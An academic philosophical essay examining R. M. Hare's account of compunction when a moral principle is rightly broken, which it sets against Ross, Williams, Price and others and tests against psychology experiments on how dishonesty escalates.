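In "Moral Conflicts", Hare first considers the answer that if the father who showed his friend the colleges made no mistake, he may have no reason to feel anything worse than disappointment for his children. The father can regret the lost picnic, but remorse would be irrational, because he does not think he did wrong. A philosopher who expects him to feel remorse has perhaps confused it with regret, or with compunction, which can be just as irrational. Hare remarks that almost everybody still feels twinges left over from early childhood on occasions when it is absurd to feel them.

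But this answer leaves him with "a lingering unease". It makes the man who can break his promise without a twinge more rational than the rest of us, yet Hare suspects that he is morally worse. Because a picnic is too trivial to settle this, Hare turns to the film *The Cruel Sea*. The commander of a corvette, a small escort ship, has to decide whether to drop depth charges on an enemy submarine while survivors are in the water. The charges will kill the survivors, but without them the submarine will escape and sink more ships. He drops them, and the film shows his anguish. Hare is tempted to call this extreme regret, since the commander has decided that he ought to do it. But he thinks that there may be something moral in the commander's state of mind that mere regret leaves out, and that we should think worse of him if he felt no anguish.

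His other examples are lies. A man brought up not to lie may decide that on this occasion he ought to, but the decision does not remove the effects of his upbringing. Hare says that this is how lie detectors work. Even if Hare doesn't blush, the electrical properties of his skin change, and he is very glad that they do. A lie detector is rather poor evidence of a moral feeling, because an honest traveller who fears that border guards won't believe him may sweat as well. Hare is more careful in his account of the Berlin Wall, where he separates his guilt about the lie from his fear that the guards will catch him.

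In each case Hare relies on our thinking worse of a person who lacks the feeling. By his own standards that reaction is not enough, because it is an intuition, and our upbringing might have taught us to admire the wrong people. He says only that it is, on the whole, a good thing that most of us have acquired such feelings, and promises reasons. He does not think acquiring them is a very elevated part of moral education, since one can train a dog in much the same way, and he disagrees with the many people who think moral education consists of nothing else.

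### Ross on the same feeling

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, had already used the word "compunction" in this way. He says that when people think themselves obliged to break a promise in order to relieve somebody's distress, they still recognise a prima facie duty to keep it, and so they feel compunction, though not shame or repentance. They also recognise a duty to make it up somehow to the person they promised. Elsewhere in the chapter, Ross says that duties of reparation rest on a previous wrongful act. This breach was not wrongful, so the duty to make it up presumably comes from the promise itself, which still binds them to some extent.

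Ross and Hare describe the feeling in almost the same words but explain it differently. Ross apologises for the phrase "prima facie" because it suggests an appearance that may be an illusion, whereas he means an objective fact about the act. He compares an act's tendency to be wrong with a body's tendency to move towards another that attracts it. An act tends to be wrong because it breaks a promise, but whether it is actually wrong depends on everything about it, just as a body's actual movement depends on all the forces acting on it. The broken promise still counts against the act when other considerations outweigh it, as gravity still pulls on a body when a stronger force moves it the other way. On this account, the father who feels compunction has noticed something true about what he is doing.

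Hare borrowed "prima facie" in deference to Ross and other intuitionists, whom he called important though one-sided, and applied it to the principles people carry about with them. In his view, the father feels compunction because he learnt one of these principles as a child. If his parents had taught him that promises to children don't matter, Ross could say that he was overlooking something about his act. Hare would have to say that his parents had brought him up badly, and then explain what was bad about it.

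Lebon doubts that compunction is as common as Ross and Hare suppose. He says that if he broke a promise to save a life, he would hardly still think that he ought to have kept the promise, though he might feel some non-moral regret at letting somebody down. He finds moral regret only where there is serious moral weight on both sides, as with Sartre's student. Ross can reply that a trivial promise calls for very little compunction, which a person might easily miss in the excitement of saving a life.

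### Why a rule of thumb is not enough

Hare's reasons for wanting people to have the feeling come from his view of what principles are for. He does not set them out as one argument, but together they amount to this:

1. If a person holds a principle only as a rule of thumb, he will give it up under temptation.
2. If a principle is to withstand temptation, he must feel uneasy about breaking it.
3. He cannot switch this unease off for the occasions when breaking the principle is right.
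4. Therefore, anyone who holds the best principles firmly enough for them to do their work will feel uneasy even when he breaks one rightly.

The first premise depends on who decides whether the rule applies. Hare's gunner has no motive for deceiving himself about the range, whereas a man who can lie his way out of trouble will easily "cook" his moral thinking, as Hare puts it. A rule that the man will drop as soon as he thinks he has found an exception is, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "a paper shield against temptation". Lebon thinks the dispute about the phrase "rules of thumb" is largely verbal, because everyone agrees that people mostly go by simple moral rules, but there is a practical difference. A man with only a rule of thumb is free to lie once he has persuaded himself that his case is exceptional, whereas one who holds the principle as Hare wants must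 also put up with feeling bad about lying.

The second premise needs some defence, because fear of discovery also keeps people honest. But fear does little to restrain someone who is sure that nobody will find out, and that person is the most likely to need restraining. Psychologists would have to test whether unease restrains him any better.

Hare supports the third premise by saying that he cannot simply abolish his good upbringing, "nor should I wish to". The claim that he cannot is too strong, since poker players learn to bluff, and surgeons to cut people open, without compunction. But poker games and operations are common and easy to recognise, so parents and teachers can build exceptions for them into the principles they teach. Nobody can learn in advance an exception for every unusual situation in which a lie would be right, such as having a refugee in one's luggage.

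The second half is more convincing. A man about to tell a harmful lie often believes that it is justified. If his unease disappeared whenever he believed this, it would disappear in the cases where he needed it. He cannot arrange to feel uneasy only when his lie is really unjustified, because he could identify those cases only by using the same judgment that the unease was supposed to check.

Suppose a man is tempted to lie 100 times. On 5 of these occasions the lie would do 10 units of good on balance, and on the other 95 it would do 4 units of harm. He can follow one of three policies. The first is never to lie. The second is to lie whenever it seems best to him, in which case he tells all 5 good lies but also misjudges 30 of the bad ones and tells those too. The third is to allow himself to lie but feel compunction each time, which does him 1 unit of harm. The compunction makes him think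 twice, so he tells only 3 bad lies, but he also misses one of the good ones.

| Policy | Good lies | Bad lies | Good done | Harm done | Discomfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never lie | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Lie whenever it seems best | 5 | 30 | +50 | −120 | 0 | **−70** |
| Lie, but with compunction | 4 | 3 | +40 | −12 | −7 | **+21** |

The man who simply uses his judgment does worst, although he means well every time and recognises every justified lie. He would do better to follow an absolute rule, and better still to have a principle that he can break but dislikes breaking. This applies the idea of acceptance utility to the feeling as well as the principle.

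Of the 7 units of discomfort on the last line, 4 come from lies that he was right to tell. If he could feel compunction only about the 3 bad lies, he would score +25. But if he tried to avoid the other 4 units by feeling no unease when he was sure a lie was justified, he would lose the protection altogether and fall back to −70, because on the second policy he was sure all 35 times.

The result depends a great deal on how well compunction works. If it had failed to prevent 10 bad lies instead of 3, the total would have been −14, and he would have done better never to lie. The same would be true if he had lost more than 4 units through feeling wretched about each lie, since the lies are worth only 28 in all. Hare's lecture doesn't establish that real people are like the man on the last line. But the figures illustrate that somebody who cares only about results can have a good reason to want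 a feeling that is often out of place.

### Is compunction fitting, or only useful?

Hare's argument so far would hold even if compunction at a right act were always a mistake. A visitor who steps on to a glass floor at the top of a tower may be frightened even though she knows it will hold her. Her fear is mistaken, because she is in no danger. But she would be foolish to want to lose her fear of long drops, and she may not be able to keep it without sometimes feeling it on glass floors. Hare has given us the same kind of reason to want compunction.

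The argument from guilt to genuine dilemmas did not distinguish feelings that are accurate from feelings that a good person would have. As Yao explains, Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warned philosophers in 2000 not to confuse the two, and called an accurate emotion "fitting". Envy can be fitting, because a rival has something good that one lacks, and still be wrong to feel. A review of their later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a racist joke, which may be funny, and so give a reason of fit to be amused, even though there are moral reasons not to be. D'Arms and Jacobson use the term "moralistic fallacy" for inferring that an emotion is fitting because it is good to feel, or unfitting because it is bad to feel.

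Anyone who argued that the commander in *The Cruel Sea* must have done wrong, because we would think badly of him if he felt no anguish, would commit this fallacy. Hare avoids it. He would be a worse man if he did not feel guilty at the Wall, but he concludes from this only that in some sense he thinks he ought not to lie. He also insists on separating the appraisal of acts from the appraisal of people, and says that failing to do so causes many confusions. If a traveller lied to the guards with complete ease, he would do the same right act as Hare, but Hare would think less of him. Another traveller might be so firmly truthful that he could not tell the lie, and the police would take Fräulein Schmidt away. He would do the wrong thing, but his friends might still admire the character that made him do it.

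This separation explains how a feeling can do a person credit without showing that his act was wrong. But whether the feeling is fitting depends on the thought it contains. If Hare's guilt contains the thought that he ought not, all things considered, to be telling this lie, it is unfitting, because on his own account the lie is right. If it contains only the thought that he is breaking a principle he holds, it is fitting, but this standard is too easily met. A man from a family of duellists who sensibly refuses a duel and feels that he has disgraced himself is also breaking a principle he holds, so his feeling would count as fitting too.

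There is a third possibility between these. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a person can be convinced that he must lie, say because only a lie will save his father, and also that lying remains bad in some significant way. It argues that talk of compunction is out of place unless he has a concept of badness that continues to matter even though it does not decide what he should do. Ross can easily supply one, since on his view the lie really has a feature that counts against it. Hare has more difficulty, because once critical thinking has taken account of how the lie affects what people want, including any wish the guards have not to be deceived, there is nothing else about the lie for the word "bad" to describe.

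Hare's best answer is probably that accuracy is the wrong standard for compunction. He thinks moral judgments prescribe actions rather than report facts, so he need not suppose that compunction reports a fact. He can still criticise some twinges as absurd and defend others by asking whether critical thinking would lead us to teach the principles behind them. It would presumably lead us to teach children not to lie, and it would not lead us to teach them the duellists' code. So he can say which kinds of compunction are worth having, not only that compunction is useful. But this test applies to principles, so it doesn't settle whether someone who tells a particular lie has anything to feel compunction about.

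Wallin's doctoral thesis, *Affective Engagement*, offers a way to close the gap. Wallin argues that we express our cares and commitments through our emotions, and that whether an emotion fits depends on the particular person who has it. He denies that emotions are fitting because they represent their objects accurately. A father who is committed to keeping his word could then fittingly feel compunction about the picnic, even if the promise had no further importance once he had weighed everything. But the duellist is committed to his code too, so his shame may be equally fitting. Hare would want to say that one of these men would be better off without his commitment, and to say so he has to go back to critical thinking.

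The fitting strength of compunction can also differ from the useful strength. A fitting emotion is proportionate to its object, and the guards at the Wall have little ground for complaint, so lying to them warrants little unease. For Hare, the right amount of unease about lying is the amount that does the most good over a lifetime, which may be considerably more than any single lie warrants. Parents who want truthful children might reasonably bring them up to feel worse about small lies than those lies warrant.

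The archangel, who sees at once what is best and needs no learnt dispositions, illustrates the difference between Hare and Ross. On Hare's view, an archangel who broke a promise to some children for a sufficient reason would presumably feel no compunction, and would be none the worse for that. On Ross's view he could hardly fail to feel it, because he would see more clearly than anyone that the promise still counted. For Hare, then, compunction is a remedy for human weakness. That is a good reason for human beings to want it, but it is unlikely to satisfy a child who thinks that her father should feel bad because of what he did to her.

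### Jim and Pedro

Williams had already pressed utilitarians about such feelings in his half of *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. In its most famous example, which Williams also describes in *Against Utilitarianism*, a man called Jim arrives in the square of a small South American town, where twenty local people are tied up against a wall. A captain explains that he picked them at random and is about to have them killed to discourage protests against the government. Since Jim is an honoured visitor, the captain offers him the privilege of killing one of them. If Jim accepts, the others will go free, but if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. The prisoners and the other villagers beg Jim to accept.

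A utilitarian will tell Jim to shoot, and Jim will feel terrible about it. Williams argues that, strictly, a utilitarian can give this feeling no weight. If shooting is the best thing to do before anyone takes Jim's feelings into account, then from a utilitarian point of view it is irrational for him to feel bad about it. A utilitarian might want to count the feelings anyway, because all suffering counts, whatever its cause. Williams replies by imagining a society in which most people are so prejudiced against a small racial minority that they are miserable just knowing it is there. If their misery counts, it could turn out best to remove the minority. To avoid this, a utilitarian must ignore distress that people feel only because they hold irrational views, which means ignoring Jim's too. But Jim cannot regard his horror at shooting an innocent man as an irrational disturbance, outside his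 moral self, without losing his integrity.

Hare replies that of course we all have qualms about Jim's shooting anyone. Our parents were right to bring us up to condemn the killing of innocent people, and there are good utilitarian reasons for such an upbringing. Jim's case, like the sheriff's, is too bizarre to count against it. Hare adds that even Williams seems at least to contemplate the possibility that Jim would be right to shoot. Williams has therefore shown only that decent people would reach this conclusion with the greatest repugnance, which a utilitarian can accept.

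This answers part of Williams's argument. Williams assumes that a bad feeling about the best available act must be irrational, so he has to put Jim in the same class as the bigots. Hare can separate them because Jim's horror comes from a principle that critical thinking would lead us to teach, and the bigots' misery does not. Hare could also concede that Jim may be like the man in the lying example whose compunction made him miss one good lie out of five. If Jim's upbringing made killing so repugnant to him that he could not shoot, nineteen more people would die because of a feeling that is usually very good to have.

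But Hare's explanation does not count against Williams's view of the case. If utilitarianism is true and people have had the upbringing Hare recommends, they will feel qualms about shooting. They will also feel qualms if Williams is right that more than the number of deaths matters here, and that Jim is specially responsible for what he himself does. So nobody can settle the dispute by pointing to the qualms.

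Hare also leaves it unclear whether Jim's distress should count in the decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Hare believed that a full account would give weight to all preferences, and Jim surely prefers not to feel like a murderer. With nineteen lives at stake this makes no difference, but in a closer case it might. Suppose a lie would do other people half a unit of good and cause the liar one unit of compunction. If the compunction counts, the lie is wrong only because he would feel that it was, whereas most people would expect him to feel compunction because the lie was wrong.

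Williams's *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* discusses the charge that people who refuse distasteful acts care too much about their own virtue. Williams notes that utilitarians may think well of a man for finding an act distasteful, as "a reassuring sign of good character", while holding that his distaste is largely irrelevant to what he should do. This is very close to Hare's position.

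Williams thinks that moral self-indulgence is attending to one's own disposition instead of to what the situation requires, as when a man acts out of concern for his image of himself as a great Tristan rather than out of love for Isolde. Compunction can go wrong in the same way. A father who feels bad about his children's lost afternoon is thinking about them, but if he dwells on how much worse a man he would be without the feeling, he is thinking about himself. This is a difficulty for Hare, who values compunction because it belongs to a good character. He can avoid the difficulty by saying that this is a reason for parents to cultivate the feeling in their children, and that people need not have the reason in mind when they feel compunction. But someone who knows the reason may not be able to keep it out of mind.

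### Moral holidays

Hare admits a drawback of his account. Because the principles that produce compunction are overridable, a person can go on holding one even while he breaks it for fun. Hare calls this a "moral holiday", though he does not much like the phrase. Inviolable principles, which he attributes to Elizabeth Anscombe, would rule out such holidays, but he thinks they lead to an impasse whenever two of them conflict.

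Hare says that even a moderately good man will feel compunction whichever way he resolves a moral conflict, and also if he takes a moral holiday, for example by breaking a promise for fun. The more serious the occasion, the stronger the compunction. His compunction helps to explain in what sense the man on holiday still holds his principle, because minding the breach shows that the principle still has some influence on him. Hare contrasts him with a "So what?" moralist, who can admit without a qualm that he ought to do something and then not do it. For such a person, "ought" no longer guides action.

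The same fact makes compunction a poor guide to whether a particular breach was justified. In the figures for lying, the man feels the same 1 unit of discomfort about his 3 bad lies as about his 4 good ones. Remorse should be a better guide, since Hare holds that a well-grounded breach gives no occasion for it. But a man who has cooked his thinking believes his bad lie was well grounded, so he will feel no remorse until he reconsiders it more honestly. Compunction may give him a reason to reconsider, unless he comes to accept it as a consequence of taking a moral holiday.

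## Can one mind both approve a breach and be troubled by it?

At the Berlin Wall, Hare is sure that he ought to lie and feels guilty about lying. Most people have been in a similar state, and neither side denies that it exists. Williams argued that a person could not stay in it if she accepted Hare's explanation of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that J. L. Mackie raised the same objection in a 1985 work. Suppose a woman who accepts Hare's theory tells a lie that saves her father. She believes that the lie is right, and that her compunction is worth having because people who feel it behave better over a lifetime. It is not clear that she can believe this and still be troubled by the lie itself.

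Williams (1985), in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, contrasts two views of a disposition such as truthfulness. A utilitarian looking at it from outside sees a device that makes people act in ways that increase welfare. A truthful woman usually thinks about the lie she might tell rather than her own truthfulness, and the lie seems to her bad in itself. Hare needs her to see it this way if her truthfulness is to withstand temptation. On his theory, her truthfulness is valuable only as a means, but it works only while she does not think of truth as a means.

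In his 1988 essay, Williams denied that such responses are merely a "black-box mechanism", one that produces good acts and whose inner workings do not matter. A smoke alarm is such a mechanism. Someone whose alarm goes off whenever she makes toast can be glad it is sensitive while knowing there is no fire. Her mind is not divided, because hearing the alarm does not involve seeing the kitchen as on fire. If compunction were like the alarm, she could easily feel it while approving of the lie. But she could also wait for it to stop, as she does with the alarm, and it would do little to keep her honest.

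Knowing where the feeling came from does not by itself create the difficulty. A biologist may believe that parents love their children because such love helped their ancestors' offspring survive, and still love her own children as much as anyone does. But she need not think this is the only reason her children matter. Hare's critical thinker has to accept something closer to that about lies, because the only thing that counts for her is how far people get what they prefer.

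A. W. Price, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Hare, states the objection in terms of principles. A person can sensibly use a quick method and correct the result later, as when she judges a distance by eye and then measures it. It is harder to accept a theory on which people should assent to principles whose content the theory cannot support. "Never lie" is absolute, and no principle about satisfying preferences is equivalent to it. The problem would not arise if she forgot the theory whenever she had to act, but Hare's theory is for people who have learnt both kinds of thinking and cannot easily keep one out of mind.

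### The commander

In *Moral Thinking*, Hare anticipated the objection that critical and intuitive thinking cannot go on together. He compared it to denying that a commander in battle can think at the same time about his tactics, the aim of victory, and the principles he learnt in training, such as economy of force and concentration of force.

The example of the commander would be a good reply if Williams had meant that people cannot attend to so much at once, since a competent commander does think about means, ends and general maxims together. However, Price points out that the commander's principles work like rules of thumb, which he applies only as long as they remain the best way to reach his goal. Hare himself had said that breaking a rule of thumb "excites no compunction".

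This is slightly unfair to the commander, since training also gives him principles he can hold on to when he is frightened. Suppose he has learnt to keep his forces together but decides that today he will win only by dividing them. He may well feel uneasy about giving the order, but because he might lose. If he were certain of winning, he would have no reason for unease, and after the victory nobody would think he had anything to answer for. The comparison does not explain compunction, which is the unease that remains when a person is certain that she is right.

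The comparison does not cover Hare's other commander, the captain of the corvette in *The Cruel Sea*. He also has tactics, an aim and principles of war, and presumably they all favour dropping the depth charges, but his anguish is about the men in the water. To cover him, Hare would have to add the thought that it is terrible to kill these men, and the captain does not think this as a way of winning the war. Williams asked whether a thought of that kind can survive alongside the belief that only the total satisfaction of preferences matters, and the comparison does not settle this.

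### A badness that does not decide

Price thinks the woman needs a concept of badness that still applies to her lie after she has rightly decided to tell it, and that Hare should be willing to admit one. Since Hare already lets "ought" become overridable at the intuitive level, he could let wholly new concepts develop there, under the general guidance of critical thinking. One might be a use of "morally bad" that belongs to moral philosophies Hare otherwise rejects.

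Hare's lecture contains some material for such a concept. He says that for the plain man the moral words have a firmly attached descriptive meaning, almost as if the accepted principles were true by definition. Calling an act wrong partly means that it is a lie, a broken promise, or something else on a familiar list. In that sense the woman's lie is still wrong, however good her reasons are. But a merely descriptive judgment need not trouble anybody, since Hare's "So what?" moralist can agree that the act is on the list and do it without a qualm.

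So the concept must also have some prescriptive force, and this creates a difficulty for Hare. If in calling this lie "bad" she tells herself not to tell it, she is telling herself both to lie and not to lie. Hare usually answers that she still holds the general principle but does not apply it in this case. It is then hard to see why she should be troubled about *this* lie. She needs a consideration that counts against this particular lie without amounting to a verdict. Rabinowicz came to favour a repair of Hare's argument that supplies one, in which a person balances several outweighable "oughts". But each of those "oughts" comes from somebody's preference, so the lie would be bad only so far as somebody minded it.

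In his memoir of Hare, Price (2004) had suggested another intermediate state, in which a person might sincerely accept a rule's guidance, and so feel compunction if she knowingly breaks it, without strictly assenting to the rule itself. He left open whether Hare's account of prescriptions has room for this. It probably does not, at least as it stands, because for Hare assenting to a prescription seems to be nothing more than letting it guide one's choices.

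Price thinks that a person who is troubled by an act while clearly aware that critical thinking approves of it is as hard for Hare to explain as one who knowingly breaks a prescription she fully accepts. But Hare became more flexible about weakness of will, and in a late encyclopedia article he allowed that some cases may involve something like Plato's division of the soul, which Plato introduced to make room for conscious self-contradiction. If Hare can say this about a man who knowingly breaks his diet, he can say it about a woman who is troubled by a lie she approves of. But he thinks that something has gone wrong with the dieter, whereas he thinks better of the woman for being troubled, so he would have to recommend to good people a kind of division he otherwise treats as a failure.

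### Taking turns

The two kinds of thinking might instead take place at different times. Hare reserves most critical thinking for moments of leisure, and Price describes the archangel and the prole as roles that each of us learns to alternate between. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, illustrates this with a tennis player who reacts by instinct during a match and later studies her strokes on videotape. Nobody would say she has a divided mind. If moral thinking worked the same way, a person would never have to see her lie as bad in itself and, at the same moment, as a means to the best result.

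Williams thought it artificial to suppose that someone could alternate between a serious commitment to her friends and reflections so foreign to it, depending on how busy she was. If she remembered these reflections under pressure, she might lose her nerve, so she would need what he calls "willed forgetting". The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had faced a social form of this problem, since he thought that enlightened utilitarians might have to keep some of their conclusions secret from everybody else. Williams argues that Hare needs a similar barrier within a single person. But the theorist and the self whose dispositions she is theorising about are the same person, and Williams calls the attempt to separate them "an imposed and illusory dissociation".

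*The Coherence of Two-Level Utilitarianism* (1994), one of several discussions of this problem in *Utilitas*, considers the suggestion that the two halves of the contradiction never come vividly to mind together. It says that this, if it can be made to work, is "a sort of mystification".

Hare has a more immediate reason to be dissatisfied with alternation, because it leaves no room for compunction. At the Wall, he feels guilty while he is telling the lie. Alternation could explain a woman who lies coolly and feels bad that evening, or one who hates telling the lie and is content with it a week later, but not someone who has both attitudes at once.

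### Wearing both hats

Goldstick (2002), in *The ‘Two Hats’ Problem in Consequentialist Ethics*, accepts the division and argues that a person can live with it. He thinks a largely deontological conscience, one that treats certain acts as duties or as forbidden apart from their results, will probably bring about the best results. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, therefore has reason to want one. Goldstick admits that the strategy is painful and "a counsel of imperfection at best". But he holds that, given ethical cognitivism, the view that moral judgments express beliefs that can be true or false, the strategy need not be psychologically impossible, inconsistent or even self-deceptive.

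His main claim, which Troy Jollimore quotes in *Goldstick on the 'Two Hats' Problem* (2003), is that such a person can feel that she is under a direct obligation without at all believing that she is. Similarly, the visitor on the glass floor feels that she is in danger but believes that she is not. She neither contradicts nor deceives herself, because the feeling is not a second belief.

This is a good answer to the charge that the divided mind is impossible, but it does not show that a person would have any reason to endorse her feeling. If a pill would stop the visitor feeling afraid until she came down from the tower, she would be sensible to take it. The woman who lies for her father might likewise be certain that the lie is right, and be offered a pill that would remove only her compunction about this lie. Hare's reasons for wanting people to have the feeling concern its effects over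 a lifetime, which the pill would not change, so they give her no reason to refuse it. But many people would think that someone who took it did not really mind about lying.

It is also doubtful whether Hare can use Goldstick's defence, because he was not a cognitivist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his early account implies that sincerely assenting to a judgment that one ought to do something means having an overriding desire to do it. Such a judgment resembles a feeling much more than a belief does, so judgment and feeling are harder to separate. Hare also said that someone who feels guilty about a lie does, in a sense, think she ought not to be telling it. His description of guilt seems more accurate than Goldstick's, but it puts the conflict back into the liar's moral thinking, where Williams had located it.

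Jollimore finds it difficult to see how a consequentialist could knowingly cultivate feelings that conflict with her moral beliefs. Goldstick had argued that deontologists must also allow for divided minds. Jollimore replies that a deontologist's mind is divided only when she faces a genuine dilemma of a kind that traditional consequentialism cannot recognise. She is torn because two of her obligations really do conflict, so her divided mind fits her situation.

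Hare can answer the first of these points. Parents instill the feeling in a person before she can think critically, so she need only decide to keep it. He has less to say about the second, though Jollimore asks for more than the case requires. The woman's two attitudes would both make sense without a genuine dilemma, as long as the truth she owed still counted for something after her father's need outweighed it. Ross believed this about broken promises, but Hare's critical thinking gives such obligations no weight beyond people's preferences.

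### The child who learns both

If parents have to instil the feeling, they must decide what to tell the child. McDonough argues that a pupil educated on Hare's plan would learn two conflicting sets of moral standards. She would first learn simple principles and a strong dislike of breaking them. Later she would learn that, from the critical point of view, these principles are only "useful fictions", rough substitutes for a moral truth that is mostly out of human reach. He calls the result "schizophrenic", meaning loosely that her moral outlook is split.

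McDonough concedes that educators might tolerate some discomfort if critical thinking were rare, but he argues that it cannot be rare, because general principles conflict constantly and even a single principle often takes judgment to apply. He follows J. O. Urmson, a contributor to *Hare and Critics*, who found it absurd to treat the picnic as a conflict between two rules. Hardly anybody has a firm rule about showing friends round. People may have a principle of not betraying their friends, but they need to think about the particular case to know what that principle requires.

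McDonough also uses one of Hare's examples, the rule of suffering fools gladly. Hare wrote that if we found ourselves breaking it, we should pull ourselves up both because the result was worse on that occasion and because we were getting into bad habits. He accepted that people would apply act-utilitarian thinking to nearly all their acts to some degree. McDonough concludes that Hare's pupil has to be archangel and prole at once, and cannot alternate between them.

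The example shows that the two kinds of thinking overlap, but not that the overlap is painful. Someone who snaps at a fool can be sorry that she hurt him and worry that her temper is getting worse, without strain between the two thoughts. The pupil's mind is divided only when critical thinking approves of something she has learnt to hate doing, or condemns something she has learnt to think right. McDonough gives good reasons to think that she will use critical thinking often, but not that its verdicts will often go against her upbringing. He also mentions in a note that Hare thought people could sometimes settle very simple conflicts by intuition alone.

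In one of McDonough's cases, which Hare took from Williams, a man has escaped from a burning aircraft and has time to go back for only one person. He can save his son, or a distinguished surgeon who would save many of the injured passengers and many later patients. Hare first says the man is unlikely to know enough to be confident he should save the surgeon. But even if he does know enough, he has been rightly brought up to put his family first, so he will probably save his son. On Hare's theory, then, the right upbringing leads him to do the wrong thing, and he can see that it is wrong.

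His compunction would not help him here either. He would presumably feel little or none about saving his son, which on this theory was the wrong act, and he would be tormented if he had saved the surgeon, which was the right one. Hare can explain this by appraising acts separately from people, so that the father is good but his act was wrong. The explanation is consistent, but it requires the father to regard rescuing his son as a mistake that it was good for him to be disposed to make. Few fathers could think that and go on loving their sons as Hare wants them to.

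McDonough takes his alternative from Aristotle, whom he reads as treating rules as crutches for people still learning to judge. A pupil's habits give her a rough outline of what matters, and practical wisdom fills in the detail. She weighs friendship and family against the general welfare instead of setting them aside whenever they conflict with it, so her mature thinking develops from what she learnt as a child. This removes the division, but it may also remove compunction. On the traditional view of virtue, which Sussman wanted to revise, a wise person is glad to do what she judges best, and it is not obvious why it should trouble her.

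McDonough's pupil could keep the feeling only if she learned that a concern can be outweighed and still count against what she does. This idea is very close to Price's concept of badness. A teacher who believes it can give the same explanation to a child and to the adult she becomes. Hare's teacher can also tell a child that lying is bad even when she has to do it. But if she asks years later what was bad about a lie that was best for everyone, he can only explain why it was good for her to be brought up to think it was bad.

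## Does compunction in people keep a broken rule weighty?

Hare's teacher can defend the pupil's upbringing only if the pupil's unease holds her back when she is tempted, and continues to do so after she has broken a principle for good reason. Psychologists can test both claims. But in most of their experiments they pay people to lie, so the results reveal more about temptation than about conflicts of duty.

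In one of the most direct tests, reported in 1964, students took either a placebo or a drug that mildly dampens the body's arousal, and then had a chance to cheat in an exam. Those who responded to the drug were twice as likely to cheat as those on the placebo (cited in Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2016, *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*). Hare needs evidence of this kind, in which experimenters alter the feeling and then watch what people do. But the students who responded to the drug may have differed from the others in other ways, and a drug that dampens guilt probably also dampens the fear of getting caught.

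### Does the unease wear off?

Garrett and colleagues suspected that the feeling weakens each time a person lies. They showed 55 participants pictures of glass jars holding between £15 and £35 in pennies. Each participant advised a partner, who was secretly working with the experimenters, on how much money each jar held. In one block of 60 trials, accurate advice earned both of them the most, so the experimenters could learn what the participant really thought each jar held. In other blocks exaggeration paid, so the experimenters could measure each lie in pounds without asking anyone to admit to it.

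When exaggerating paid the participant at the partner's expense, the lies averaged about £7 and grew over the block. When it paid both of them, the lies averaged nearly £13 and also grew. When it helped the partner but cost the participant money, people hardly exaggerated at all. In a second experiment, with 25 participants, some lies helped only the partner and cost the participant nothing. People told these lies, but the lies did not grow significantly.

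The researchers also scanned the brains of 25 people in the first experiment. When a lie served the participant, the amygdala, a region that responds to emotional events, reacted less to a lie of a given size late in the block than early on. The more this response fell from one trial to the next, the more the participant increased the lie on the following trial. In Scientific American's *Liar, Liar*, Tali Sharot, one of the researchers, explained that feeling bad the first time you cheat "curbs your dishonesty", and that the next time there is less to hold you back. Her explanation is very close to Hare's view of what compunction is for.

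However, the experiment did not measure unease. The researchers call the inference from amygdala activity to emotion speculative, and the neuroscientist Tom Johnstone, who was not involved, wanted the result replicated in a larger sample. The weaker response came before the bigger lie, but both could have had the same cause, such as the participant's growing confidence that nothing would happen.

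Hare needs unease to restrain people and to keep restraining them. If Sharot is right, the experiment suggests that it does restrain them, but that the effect fades quite quickly. The invented figures for the man tempted to lie 100 times depend on his compunction working as well on the last occasion as on the first. If it faded, he would gradually turn into the man who lies whenever it seems best to him, and who did more harm than good.

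A defender of Hare could point out that lies told only for the partner's sake did not grow, and that Hare lied at the Wall for Fräulein Schmidt's sake, at some risk to himself. But lies that benefited both people did grow, and many justified breaches also benefit both people, as when the father who shows his friend the colleges enjoys the afternoon too.

### Does one breach lead to a bigger one?

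Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues studied the growth of cheating without looking at the brain. In *The slippery slope* (2015), they gave people several rounds of a task in which they could cheat for money. The rewards of cheating rose gradually for some and jumped for others. The rewards in the last round were the same for everybody, but people cheated most if the rewards had risen gradually. When asked just before that round, people in the gradual condition agreed more strongly with various excuses for what they were doing, and this seemed to explain why they cheated more.

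This result suggests that people may cheat more because they change their minds about cheating, rather than because they get used to feeling bad. Hare would say that they had "cooked" their thinking, which he wanted compunction to guard against. Welsh and colleagues give some reason to worry that people's excuses overcome their compunction, but they did not test whether people who felt worse made fewer excuses.

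Cheating does not always grow. Effron and colleagues (2015) gave people a known number of chances to cheat and found that they cheated more on the last one, apparently because they did not want to regret missing it. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?*, noticed that Effron's participants earned the total from all 20 rounds, whereas Garrett's earned the reward from one randomly chosen round. To test whether this might explain the different results, they asked 76 students who had said they were taking part for the money to throw a die on a computer 20 times and report the results. Higher numbers paid more, and the students believed nobody could check their reports.

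Among the 38 students who knew they would be paid for only one random round, lying increased over the 20 rounds. Among the 38 who would be paid the total, it rose and then fell. The researchers fitted curves that had to start from zero, so some of the early rise comes from the method, but a separate analysis also found that the pattern depended on how students were paid. In a further experiment with 130 students, all paid the total, lying kept increasing only among those the researchers had made less satisfied with their pay. The most likely explanation is that people cheat until they have enough, which requires no change in how bad they feel about cheating.

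Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, looked for people who stop choosing between honesty and dishonesty. In their pilot experiment, 36 students judged which side of a box contained more dots. They earned 5 cents for answering "right" and half a cent for answering "left", whether or not the answer was correct. When the left side had more dots, they answered "right" on 9 per cent of trials in an unpaid practice round and on 51 per cent when they were paid. Nineteen of the 36 gave the better-paid answer every time from some point on. One started doing so on the third trial and another only on the 89th.

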